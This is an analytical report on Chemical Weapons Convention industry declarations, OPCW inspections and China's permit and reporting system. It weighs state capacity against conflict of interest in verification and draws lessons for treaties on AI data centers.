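# Chemical Weapons Convention industry declarations and inspections in state-led economies, and what they imply for AI data centers

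## What the Convention asks of the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), four states were not members in September 2025: Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed but not ratified it. Members that held chemical weapons had to destroy them, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

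The Convention also requires governments, with no end date, to declare the civilian chemical plants that could serve a weapons programme and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty from The Hague. China, where the state owns or directs much of heavy industry, has declared more such plants than any other member.

### Civilian chemicals and the ban by purpose

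Manufacturers use thiodiglycol as a solvent in inks and textile dyes. It is also a precursor, or ingredient, for sulfur mustard, the blistering agent known as mustard gas. In the 1980s Iraq bought thiodiglycol from foreign suppliers and turned it into mustard gas for its war against Iran. The liquid is the same in an ink factory and a weapons plant, so a laboratory test cannot show its intended use. Equipment can also serve both purposes. A corrosion-resistant reactor that makes pesticides one month could, with some changes, make a chemical weapons agent the next.

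The Convention defines chemical weapons by intended use rather than by a list of substances, because so many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Under Article II, every toxic chemical and precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

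The rule covers even chemicals that are on none of the Convention's lists. Chlorine, which waterworks use by the tonne, is unlisted, but it becomes a chemical weapon once somebody puts it in a bomb to poison people. A newly invented nerve agent is banned from the day a chemist first makes it for use as a weapon. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the common picture of a chemical weapon, a shell filled with poison, covers only a small part of what the treaty forbids.

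The rule is difficult for inspectors to apply because it depends on intentions, which they cannot measure. The clause on types and quantities helps because it gives them something they can measure. An ink maker that buys ten times the thiodiglycol its ink sales could use up has an excess to explain, even if it has not yet used any of it. Routine checking of industry under the Convention therefore mostly involves accounting for how much of which chemical a plant made, used, bought or sold, and confirming that the plant matches its records. This accounting covers much less than the ban does. A government must answer for any toxic chemical that it means to use as a weapon, but it has to report industrial production only in certain categories and above certain tonnages.

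### The schedules and the thresholds

Three of those categories are lists, which the Convention calls schedules. They rank chemicals by the danger they pose to the treaty, weighed against their commercial use. Schedule 1 holds weapons agents and a few close precursors, all with little or no peaceful use. According to the OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019), governments deciding whether a chemical belongs there consider, among other things, whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, could be used in a weapons programme and have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals could also be used in a weapons programme, but industry makes them in bulk. One of them is phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First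 World War and is now a raw material for polyurethane foam.

The fourth category, other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), covers plant sites that make unlisted organic chemicals above a set tonnage. The Convention calls these products "discrete organic chemicals", a term that covers nearly every carbon compound a chemist can identify by name and structure. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives are exempt. The category's boundary is hard enough to apply that the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) includes a flowchart for deciding whether a product is covered.

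A lower tonnage threshold applies to plants whose product contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because their equipment and staff are closer to what a weapons maker would need. Nerve agents are phosphorus compounds, sarin also contains fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur.

Each category has a threshold for declaration and, in most cases, a higher one for inspection. The thresholds below come from the Verification Annex in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* and from two NACWC guides for Indian companies, the *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* (for Schedule 2 inspections) and a summary of the OCPF rules. The site counts are for 31 December 2024, as the OPCW (2025) reported them to its members.

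| Category | Example | Government must declare (yearly amounts) | Inspectors may visit (yearly amounts) | Declared sites | Inspectable sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, sulfur mustard | More than 100 g for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals; any production for protective purposes | Every declared facility | 28 | 28 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | More than 1 tonne for thiodiglycol and most others; 100 kg for a more dangerous group; 1 kg for the incapacitating agent BZ | More than 10 tonnes; 1 tonne; 10 kg | 457 | 229 |
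| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes | 400 | 374 |
| OCPF | Urea (fertilizer), glyphosate (weedkiller) | More than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes at one plant of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes, on either measure | 4,617 | 4,441 |
| Total | | | | 5,502 | 5,072 |

The totals add up the four categories, so a large site with plants in two of them may count twice.

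A dye works that uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must appear in its government's declaration, but it will not receive a routine inspection because it is below the ten-tonne threshold. Half of all declared Schedule 2 sites are also below their inspection threshold. A works that uses only 900 kilograms need not be declared. The duty to declare covers companies that make, process or consume Schedule 2 chemicals, but for Schedule 3 chemicals and OCPFs it covers only producers. A foam factory that buys phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, and uses it up therefore does not have to make a site declaration.

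OCPFs make up 84 percent of declared sites and 88 percent of inspectable ones, yet governments have to report the least about them. A declaration for a Schedule 2 site names each chemical and gives its quantities and purposes. An OCPF declaration gives the site's name, location and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a band for total output, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, but does not have to name the chemicals. OCPFs also vary widely, and tonnage alone does not show how easily a site could be turned to weapons. A urea plant that runs one process around the clock would be hard to convert, while a small works that makes pesticide ingredients in batches might be far easier.

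### From the plant to The Hague

Companies report to their own government rather than to the OPCW. They do so through an office called the National Authority, which collects the figures, sends them to the OPCW in The Hague and receives its inspectors. Every member state must have a National Authority, but governments can choose where to place it and how to staff it, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019). The United Kingdom's is in the energy department, and British law requires the responsible minister to report to Parliament each year, most recently in the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. India's National Authority, the NACWC, files the declarations, and the Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals gives each declaring plant a site code.

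Each government declares by the end of March what its plants did in the previous year, and by the start of November what its Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants expect to do in the next. If a plant then plans additional activity, the government must report it at least five days before it begins. The OPCW recommends as good practice that the National Authority compare companies' figures with other sources and resolve discrepancies before filing. The first check on a declaration is therefore domestic, and its quality depends on how much the Authority knows about its country's industry.

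The Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff in The Hague, examines the declarations, chooses sites and sends inspectors. These visits are called routine inspections and imply no accusation. Inspectors check whether the site matches its declaration and whether there is any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Two bodies made up of governments oversee the Secretariat. All members meet once a year in the Conference of the States Parties, which sets the budget and therefore the number of inspections. Between those meetings, the 41-member Executive Council supervises the Secretariat and considers doubts about states' compliance. Sixteen of its seats go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so the countries with the most plants to inspect are nearly always on the Council. Any member may demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search on another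 member's territory. None has ever done so, but the Council can stop such an inspection.

By the OPCW's count, the Secretariat carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states between 1997 and the end of August 2025. It carried out 241 a year until the COVID-19 pandemic, about 80 in each of 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. The budget provides for 210 in 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW pressed the Secretariat to deliver the 241.

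That record is why people who design treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) study the Convention. It has the largest working system for inspecting a commercial industry whose products have both peaceful and military uses. International nuclear inspectors have more intrusive powers, but they deal with far fewer sites, in an industry that governments have controlled closely from the start. Like chemical companies, the companies that run AI data centers are numerous, compete with one another and guard their processes. These data centers are buildings full of specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models. The Convention has also brought foreign inspectors into commercial plants in China for more than two decades, which matters because an AI treaty without China would be of limited use.

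### Two hypotheses about state ownership

Every member has the same duties under the Convention, whatever its economic system. In a market economy the National Authority mostly deals with private companies, which it has to find, inform and if necessary compel by law. In a state-led economy the government owns or directs much of heavy industry, by holding shares, appointing managers, setting production targets or issuing licences. The difference is one of degree, since China has thousands of private chemical companies and India combines a large private industry with big state-owned producers of fertilizer and petrochemicals. Even in the most market-oriented countries, government laboratories do some of the Schedule 1 work.

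State direction may help verification (the capacity hypothesis). A government that licenses chemical plants and collects their output figures already has most of the information it needs for its OPCW declaration. It can also order a plant manager to fill in a form or admit inspectors without going to court. In a market economy, the National Authority may not know that a small company exists, and the company may not know that the Convention applies to it. If the hypothesis is right, state-led economies should have more complete site lists than comparable market economies, fewer late or mistaken declarations, and import and export figures that more closely match those of their trading partners.

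The rival view, the conflict hypothesis, starts from the fact that the state both owns the plant and writes its declaration. To hide a weapons project at a private company, a government would need the company's help or its ignorance, because the company has records, lawyers and employees that the government does not fully control. Where one hierarchy runs the ministry, the plant and perhaps the army's suppliers, the government needs neither. Civilian and military work may also share a site, which gives the state a reason to keep foreigners away from parts of it even when nothing there breaks the treaty. If this hypothesis is right, the faults should lie where routine inspections seldom reach, such as in undeclared sites, buildings closed to inspectors, or records that agree with one another because one office wrote them all.

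A state might declare its legitimate plants very accurately and still be well placed to hide an illicit one. Both possibilities are hard to test, because one would expect a long run of clean inspection reports whether the state complies or conceals competently. Evidence that the declaring government did not produce is more useful, such as a trading partner's customs figures, an inspector's own reading of plant records, or the later discovery of an undeclared site.

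## How China compiles its declarations

Nearly all public information about how China compiles its declarations comes from the Chinese government's laws, instructions to local officials and reports to the OPCW. Outsiders can check parts of this account. In July 2025 China (2025) told the Executive Council that it had always submitted "high-quality declarations on time". The Secretariat can check whether they were on time, since it publishes notes on the status of each round of filings, such as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) and *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025). It also knows the world total of declared sites, and its inspectors compare individual plants with their declarations. Nobody outside the Chinese government can see the permit files, the figures companies first submitted,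 or the changes officials made before filing.

### Permits before reports

China requires a permit to build the more sensitive chemical plants, so the state learns of them before construction. The legal basis is the Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals, which China issued in 1995 and amended in 2011, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Controlled chemicals fall into four categories. The first three correspond to the Convention's schedules, and Category 4 corresponds to its class of unlisted organic chemicals.

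China's detailed rules are set out in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018), in force since January 2019. They replaced the Ministry of Chemical Industry's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (1997), which provided for a special permit for making controlled chemicals. The chemical industry minister signed the 1997 rules on 10 March 1997, seven weeks before the Convention entered into force, so China had permits in place before its first declaration was due.

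A company needs a permit to build a factory that makes, for example, the common weedkiller glufosinate, because two of the intermediates are phosphorus compounds on Schedule 2. Both contain a chemical bond also found in the nerve agent sarin. The company applies to the industry office of its province, which has 20 working days to review the application, and the ministry in Beijing then has another 20 to decide. Within 40 working days of finishing construction, the company must ask the province to examine the plant. To catch companies that build far larger plants than they proposed, the province fails any plant whose proven capacity is at least 150 percent of its design capacity.

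The company then needs a special production permit. The province sends experts to the site, and the ministry decides whether to grant the permit, which lasts five years. The applicant must have suitable premises, equipment and staff, be able to carry out its duties under the Convention, and have committed no violations involving controlled chemicals in the past five years. So before the factory sells anything, the ministry knows who owns it, where it is, what it makes and roughly how much it could make.

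Dealers and users of Category 2 chemicals also need permits. An ink maker that buys thiodiglycol needs a permit to use it, and the seller must check that permit and keep a copy. Dealers report their sales to the province every January and July, so officials can learn of a purchase from the seller even if the buyer doesn't report it.

A small group of government-designated companies handles China's foreign trade in scheduled chemicals. Each shipment needs the ministry's approval and then a licence from the Ministry of Commerce. For exports, the importing government or its agent must guarantee that the chemical will not be used in weapons or transferred to a third country, and must name the final user. In 2015 officials approved 596 import and export applications, according to a government yearbook, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. The designated companies report their yearly trade directly to the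 ministry, so the national trade figures are based on reports from only a few companies.

The permit list has a large gap. In Category 4, the building and production permits apply only to chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. A urea plant needs neither permit, but the government still has to declare it. For plants like this, officials depend on the company coming forward or on a local office finding it. Xinjiang's Department of Industry and Information Technology passed the revised rules on to the region's prefectures in *关于转发《〈中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例〉实施细则》的通知*, which described an industry of many small, scattered companies. The department told the prefectures to count the plants making or using controlled chemicals and send in a table, which suggests that it did not have a complete register.

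Fines are low. A company that builds without approval pays 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, at most about 4,000 US dollars, and one that obstructs an international inspection pays at most 30,000 yuan. The ministry has more leverage through permits. A province can order a company to dismantle an unapproved plant, and a company with a violation on record cannot get or renew a production permit for five years. This leverage is weakest over the urea plant, which has no production permit.

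### From the factory to The Hague

The fullest description of the yearly routine is a trial work standard, *全国监控化学品数据申报和《禁止化学武器公约》宣布工作规范（试行）*. The ministry's General Office issued it on 19 February 2025, according to CIRS's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025), an entry in a database of Chinese chemical rules. It prescribes the routine, but no outsider has published a study of how closely local offices follow it.

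China compiles its declarations in two rounds each year. One covers Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants' plans for the next year, and the other covers all declarable plants' activities in the year just ending, along with imports and exports. The national implementation office, a unit of the ministry, starts each round by sending a notice, and the deadlines for companies and provinces are counted from that day. The dates in the two middle rows below are approximate and assume that the office sends its notice on the last permitted day.

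| Step | Planned activity | Past activity |
|---|---|---|
| National office sends its notice | By 15 June | By 30 November |
| Companies file, within 35 working days | Early August | About 20 January |
| Provinces report to the national office, within 50 working days | Late August | Mid-February |
| China's declaration is due in The Hague | Start of November | End of March |

The province sends the notice to the city, which passes it to the company. At the glufosinate factory, one employee with some training in chemistry fills in the forms. The company's legal representative or the head of the facility must check that the names and addresses match the business licence and that the tonnages match what the plant actually did. The company files the forms online, then prints them, stamps them with its seal and sends the paper copies back through the city to the province.

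City officials check the figures first, and can send county officials or the managers of the factory's industrial park to compare them with the plant. The province's reviewer then does the main check, comparing the factory's capacity, output, activities and number of production units with the factory's figures from earlier years, those of similar companies and the factory's permits. The province also lists the sites that have closed for good. If the national office finds a mistake, the company has three working days to correct it. The office then combines the provinces' figures, gets its superiors' approval and sends the declaration to the OPCW through diplomatic channels.

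These comparisons should catch accidental errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or a forgotten production unit. They are weaker against a company that reports the same false figure every year, because most of the data officials compare it with came from that company. The only check that does not rely on documents is a visit from the county or the park, which the standard leaves to the city's discretion.

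A company may also have to correct its data after the OPCW queries a figure or an inspection report calls for a change. It then has ten working days to supply new data through its province. The Detailed Rules also require a company that expects to exceed its declared plans to report this at least 20 working days ahead, which leaves time before the Convention's own five-day deadline.

Online filing began with the declaration of planned activity for 2016, according to the 2015 yearbook. Each company has an account and a seven-character code that shows its province and city. The work standard also requires companies to keep the same name and code for each production unit from year to year. They must use those names on the site plan and in the briefing that inspectors receive on arrival, which lets inspectors match a building to a line in the declaration.

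In April 2015, the office that runs this system moved from the ministry's department for raw materials, which deals with the chemical industry, to its department for production safety, according to the same yearbook. A joint meeting of 17 government bodies, including the foreign and defence ministries, sits above the office. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), the joint meeting coordinates policy, proposes changes to the law and arranges the reception of inspectors. It does not appear to check plants' figures, and it seldom meets in full. GMT8 Press' *Inter-Ministerial Joint Meeting on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) reported its seventh plenary in May 2025.

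A trade body, the China Controlled Chemicals Association, helps companies with the forms. In *The brief Introduction of China Controlled Chemicals Association(CCCA) and it's work achievements*, its vice director-general, Qi (2016), reported 276 members and 22 training sessions for more than 2,600 people. The association also publishes a bulletin and runs groups in which companies that make phosgene or phosphorus compounds share advice on compliance. Membership is voluntary, and Qi worried most about businesses that had not joined. Qi cited an estimate of more than 70,000 small chemical businesses in China, many of whose owners knew little about the law. Most may have nothing to declare, but the threshold for unlisted organic chemicals is 200 tonnes a year, or about eight lorry loads, so a business can be small by Chinese standards and still belong in the declaration.

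### The catalogue of organic chemicals

Even a willing company may not know whether its product has to be declared. The Convention defines an organic chemical as any compound of carbon except carbon oxides, carbon sulfides and metal carbonates. A manager who knows a product by its trade name has to work out whether it fits that definition, whether it contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and which OPCW product group code describes it.

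One chemical can fit several codes, so the work standard ranks them. A substance used in both pesticides and dyes, for example, goes under pesticides. The glufosinate factory must therefore enter 591, the pesticide code, as its main activity rather than 516, the code for its two intermediates. Counting output is also complicated. A plant does not report an unlisted organic chemical if it turns all of it into something else in the same production unit, but if it pipes part of it to another unit, it reports that part. Plants may also have to report by-products. Makers of hexafluoropropylene, a raw material for non-stick plastics, also produce some perfluoroisobutylene, a highly toxic gas on Schedule 2, and must report it even though they usually treat and burn it on site.

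To help companies declare unlisted chemicals, China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 of them in 2018, which it described in a position paper for the OPCW (China 2023). Each entry gives the chemical's official name, any common name, Chemical Abstracts Service registry number, product group code, formula, structure and main use, and whether it contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. A company can look up the registry number, which is often on the safety data sheet, and copy the product group code into its form. China's National Authority issued the catalogue in 2019, after what the paper calls a joint cross-check with the Secretariat, and anyone can download it for free.

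The paper does not describe how thorough the cross-check was, but chemists anywhere can check the entries themselves, which makes the catalogue the easiest part of the Chinese system to verify from outside. The catalogue also addresses a real weakness, since the same paper, citing the Secretariat's inspection findings, lists product group codes and the number of plants among the items that governments most often get wrong. It cannot settle every case, because the definition is open-ended and a new compound counts once a plant makes enough of it, whether or not it has an entry. The catalogue also cannot reveal a plant that never filed.

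### How many sites China declares

The number of sites China declares fell by almost a quarter between 2008 and 2015 and has changed little since. The first row below comes from China (2008), a report to the OPCW; the 2015 row comes from the yearbook; and the 2023 row comes from the foreign ministry's 2023 report.

| Year | Declared sites | Inspectable sites | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
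| 2008 | 1,855 | 1,737 | About a third |
| 2015 | 1,425 | | A quarter of declared sites |
| 2016 | 1,347 | | |
| 2023 | 1,450 | 1,390 | About 28% of inspectable sites |

The 2023 total appears to be the latest that China has published. It is consistent with the OPCW's figures, since 1,390 sites would make up 27 percent of the OPCW's world total for the end of 2024. Because both figures rely on China's declarations, the match shows only that China reported the same number at home and to the OPCW.

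It is unclear why the count fell. In 2008 the Chinese government described its chemical plants as "large in number, small in scale and frequent in transformation". Mergers and closures could have cut the number of sites while output grew, and Qi was still calling for more mergers in 2016. Officials may also have removed sites that had declared by mistake. A more worrying possibility is that some plants dropped out of the reporting system but kept operating. The lists of closed sites that provinces submit each year would help distinguish between these explanations, but China has not published them.

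The 2015 total consisted of 38 Schedule 2 sites, 176 Schedule 3 sites and 1,211 sites for unlisted organic chemicals. The last group made up 85 percent of the total, almost the same share as worldwide. China had about 44 percent of the world's Schedule 3 sites but only 8 percent of its Schedule 2 sites, which reflects its strength in bulk chemicals. These two shares are rough because they compare China's 2015 figures with the OPCW's world totals for 2024. Permits cover all the Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants but only some of the plants in the third group, so the state's independent knowledge is more complete for the 214 scheduled sites than for the other 1,211.

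There is no public breakdown of China's declared sites by state and private ownership. The ministry could probably produce one, because every declaration form has a line for the owner's name. The 2008 report and Xinjiang's notice both describe many small plants, which suggests that large state groups do not own most of the declared sites, though a small plant can also belong to a local government. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot test whether state-owned plants report more accurately than private ones, which would be the most direct test of the capacity hypothesis inside China.

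China's filings also cover Hong Kong and Macao, which have their own rules and submit their data through Beijing. They leave out Taiwan, which has a large chemical industry. In 2008 the Chinese government reported that it was still looking for a way to apply the Convention there.

### The Institute of Chemical Defence

China's declared work with Schedule 1 chemicals takes place at the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Academy of Military Sciences. The Convention lets each member run one "single small-scale facility" for such chemicals, with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres, and caps each member's total holdings at one tonne. A member may also make up to ten kilograms a year at one other facility for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks and detectors. According to the 2015 yearbook, China declared a small-scale facility and a ten-kilogram laboratory, both at the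 Institute.

Under the Detailed Rules, anyone who makes or uses Category 1 chemicals, including the Institute, reports directly to the ministry in Beijing. All other plants, such as the glufosinate factory, report through their city and province. The forms and dates also differ. Governments must forecast Schedule 1 production at least 90 days before the year begins, a month earlier than for Schedules 2 and 3. The Secretariat tracks these forecasts separately, as in the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). China sent its forecast for 2016 in September 2015. It also reports each year on its programme for protection against chemical weapons. The published rules do not specify how the industry and defence ministries divide the work of preparing these documents.

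This arrangement keeps military data away from hundreds of local officials, but it also removes the layers of review that an ordinary plant's figures go through. International inspections partly make up for this. OPCW staff made a technical visit to the small-scale facility in June 2019, and China received one Schedule 1 inspection in 2022, during the pandemic. The OPCW has also designated the Institute's analytical chemistry laboratory to test samples.

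Inspectors can check the quantities the Institute declares against what they find in its declared rooms. The Detailed Rules forbid making Category 1 chemicals in any facility the ministry has not designated, but only the Chinese government can enforce that rule at military sites it has not declared. The United States doubts whether China has fully declared its past weapons programme, and checking the Institute's figures cannot settle that question.

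## How accurate and complete industry declarations are

A declaration that arrives on time can still contain errors, or omit a plant that should be listed even if it describes all the others correctly. The Secretariat can tell from the date whether a declaration is late and can find many errors by visiting sites, but it has no comparable way to find a missing plant.

### Punctuality

In 2024 governments had until 30 March to declare what their plants had done in the previous year. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), 88 states declared plants or other activities for 2023, and 68 of them (77 percent) met the deadline. Ten more filed within 30 days after it, and the other ten filed later. China's declaration arrived on 28 March, so its claim to file on time was true for that round. Governments were more punctual with their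 forecasts. Of the 39 states with Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plants to declare, 37 met the deadline of 1 November 2024.

These counts understate lateness, because the Secretariat treats a declaration of past activities as on time if any part of it met the deadline. Even so, punctuality has improved. Forty-seven states were late with their declarations for 2007, the year the Executive Council called on all members to meet the deadlines. The number stayed above 30 for another five years, but since the declarations for 2013 it has ranged between 8 and 28.

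Most governments also keep their lists current. The OPCW reported that they updated the entries for 99.5 percent of OCPFs in 2024, although an update can simply repeat the previous year's entry.

A missing declaration is harder to interpret than a late one, because members with nothing to declare do not have to file. For 2023, 14 of the 193 members chose to confirm that they had nothing to declare, and another 91 sent nothing. Most of those 91 probably have no declarable industry, but a government that had never looked for declarable plants would also send nothing. The Secretariat wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but did not file for 2023, asking whether those activities were still declarable. It can spot this kind of gap only where a state has declared something before.

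### What inspectors found

Routine inspections are the main test of a declaration's accuracy. The OPCW carried out 200 in 2024, of which 137 were at OCPFs, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 11 at Schedule 1 facilities. It published the results by type, as it had for the 196 inspections in 2023. The categories in the table may overlap, so they do not add up to a total.

| Result | Meaning | 2023 | 2024 |
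|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A serious doubt that inspectors could not resolve | 0 | 0 |
| Issue requiring further attention | A lesser problem still open when inspectors finished | 10 | 11 |
| Request for more information in declarations | The declaration needs an addition or clarification | 116 | 108 |
| Site not inspectable | A declaration error had put the site on the inspection list | 2 | 3 |

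When inspectors record an uncertainty, the Convention's Verification Annex requires the OPCW's Director-General to ask the government for clarification and, if the doubt remains, to inform the Executive Council without delay. Two years without an uncertainty mean that no inspection team left a declared site with a doubt it considered serious enough to start this process. Governments and plant managers have a strong incentive to produce a missing record before the team leaves, so they probably resolve some doubts during the visit.

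An issue requiring further attention stays open after the visit, and the government has to follow it up. For example, a plant might not have found its purchase records in time. Inspectors have to judge how serious a problem is, and governments sometimes dispute their judgement. In its 2023 position paper, China asked the Secretariat to reduce "ambiguity and arbitrary discretion" in evaluating inspection results and called for a better way to settle disagreements.

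Requests for more information are by far the most common result, and they mean that inspectors compared a declaration with the site and found something to add or clarify. Inspectors made such requests after 54 percent of inspections in 2024 and 59 percent in 2023. The OPCW's published totals do not separate trivial omissions from important ones, but inspectors graded few of the problems they found as issues and none as uncertainties, which suggests that most were clerical.

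The sites that turned out not to be inspectable were all OCPFs. A company could cause this error by declaring 250 tonnes of output when the correct figure was 150, or by counting a product that the Convention exempts. These cases point to confusion about the rules, since nobody hiding a weapons project would want to attract inspectors. Inspectors found five such sites in 265 OCPF inspections over the two years, or about 2 percent. If that rate held for all 4,441 inspectable OCPFs, about 80 would not belong on the inspection list. The estimate is rough, because five is a small number and the Secretariat does not choose sites purely at random. Inspections also cannot show how many plants that belong on the list are missing from it, because inspectors visit only sites already listed.

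Inspectors also based their results mostly on records, interviews and what they could see of the equipment. They took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024, and in only one inspection in 2023.

Clean inspection reports are normal everywhere, so they are limited evidence about any one country. China told other members that it received 75 industry inspections between 2018 and 2022, and that all the reports showed it meeting its obligations. The UK government reported that its five OPCW inspections in 2025, one of them at a store for old chemical weapons, ended without unresolved issues. The OPCW does not publish its results by country, so outsiders cannot compare how many corrections each government's declarations needed.

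### What governments get wrong

Citing the Secretariat's inspection findings, China listed the items that governments most often declare wrongly:

- a plant's main activities
- the production capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals
- the product group codes of unlisted organic chemicals
- the approximate number of plants making those chemicals
- the number of plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

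Several of these items require judgement as well as record-keeping. The Convention defines production capacity as the amount of a chemical that a plant could make in a year with its actual process. Where possible, the figure comes from a test run under conditions that maximise output. This is simple for a plant that makes one chemical all year, but a works that makes ten chemicals in turn in the same reactor has to decide how much of the year to assume for each. Counting plants also requires judgement, because the Convention defines a plant as a "relatively self-contained" area or building. Two production lines that share a boiler and a control room could reasonably count as one plant or two.

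Some of these errors also matter more than others. A wrong product code for a dye factory probably doesn't mislead anyone about the factory's potential to make weapons. An understated capacity is more serious because it hides how much of a precursor the plant could produce. A wrong count of the plants that handle phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine is also more serious, because that count is one of the few clues in an OCPF declaration to how easily someone could convert the site.

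To reduce these errors, China asked the Secretariat to explain in more detail how to declare main activities, specify a method for calculating Schedule 2 capacity, assign codes to common organic chemicals and set criteria for classifying the sites that make them. It also proposed an OPCW database of organic chemicals for member states, similar to China's own catalogue. China assumes that the errors are misunderstandings, and the fact that governments declared some sites unnecessarily supports that view. Clearer rules would also make dishonest declarations easier to challenge, because as long as there are several defensible ways to calculate capacity, a government can explain away a low figure as a difference of method.

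### When trading partners' figures disagree

The Secretariat can compare a member's declared imports and exports with the figures its trading partners declare. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that every member must declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each country during the year.

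Suppose Country A declares exports of 500 tonnes of triethanolamine to Country B. Cosmetics makers use this chemical, but it is also on Schedule 3 as a precursor for nitrogen mustard, a blistering agent. Country B declares imports of only 380 tonnes. The 120-tonne gap is well above the 30-tonne threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals, so the Secretariat records a transfer discrepancy. It asks both governments for the cause, and the OPCW (2022) has published guidance to help them find it. The last ship may have left Country A in December and docked in Country B in January, or someone in Country B may have taken 120 tonnes without recording it.

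Most transfers above the declaration threshold show mismatches like this. In the declarations for 2023, the OPCW reported discrepancies in 567 of 807 such transfers (70 percent). They involved 89 states. The declarations for 2022 were similar, with discrepancies in 592 of 835 transfers (71 percent).

China attributes the mismatches to differences in how governments compile their trade data, and rules out neglect and deliberate falsehood. It cites the conclusions of many OPCW meetings and consultations. The OPCW (2017) reviewed the discrepancies in the declarations for 2015 and similarly found that the most common cause was governments applying the members' joint decisions on trade reporting in different ways. However, the review relied on the causes that governments gave, and a government that had diverted a shipment would be unlikely to report it.

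The bookkeeping explanation is plausible because the reporting rules differ from ordinary commercial practice. OPCW guidance for National Authorities defines the exporter as the country that dispatched the chemical, which may not be the country that made it (OPCW, 2024). Customs law and company invoices may use other definitions. Another language version of the guidance gives a hypothetical example in which a trading company sells 40 tonnes from State A to State B but ships them through a port in neighbouring State C (OPCW, 2024). State C correctly declares an export to State B, but State B relies on the trading company's papers and declares an import from State A. This one shipment produces two discrepancies, because State A declared no such export and State B declared no import from State C. State B can remove both by amending its declaration. Because of cases like this, the number of discrepancies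 can exceed the number of shipments behind them.

Governments also collect data from different sets of companies. The UK government sets no minimum quantity for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 data, so even small traders must report. In 2025, 253 British organisations supplied figures for the national totals, although only nine declared Schedule 2 activities above the threshold and none declared Schedule 3 production. A trading partner that asks only its larger companies will report a smaller total for the same trade. China's trade figures come from a few designated companies, which should make them easier to compile, but they still won't match those of a partner that counts differently.

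Bookkeeping and diversion should leave different patterns in the data. The table assumes that an importing country is hiding part of what it received.

| Evidence | Expected from bookkeeping | Expected from diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Figures for the next year | A shortfall followed by a matching surplus, if the cause was a shipment at the turn of the year | A shortfall with no later surplus |
| Other countries' figures | The missing tonnes appear under another trading partner | The missing tonnes appear nowhere |
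| Direction of the gaps | The importer's figure is sometimes too high and sometimes too low | The importer's figure is repeatedly too low |
| Chemicals affected | Mainly the chemicals with the most trade | Precursors that a particular weapon would require |
| Shipping and purchase records | The records account for every tonne | Records are missing, or the buyer cannot show how it used the chemical |

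The Secretariat holds the declarations needed for every test except the one in the last row, for which it would need help from customs offices and companies. Outsiders cannot run them because the OPCW's annual reports give the number of discrepancies but not the countries, chemicals or tonnages.

The published figures suggest that bookkeeping is the main cause. Diversion is unlikely to be the general explanation when 89 states are involved, and the steady rate of about 70 percent suggests a fault in the reporting system. For Schedule 1 chemicals, by comparison, both governments must notify the Secretariat before each shipment, so they do not have to reconstruct the trade from yearly totals. Of the 29 Schedule 1 transfers declared for 2023, 28 appeared in both governments' records. These shipments are few and governments watch them closely, but the result suggests that trade figures can match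 when both sides report each shipment.

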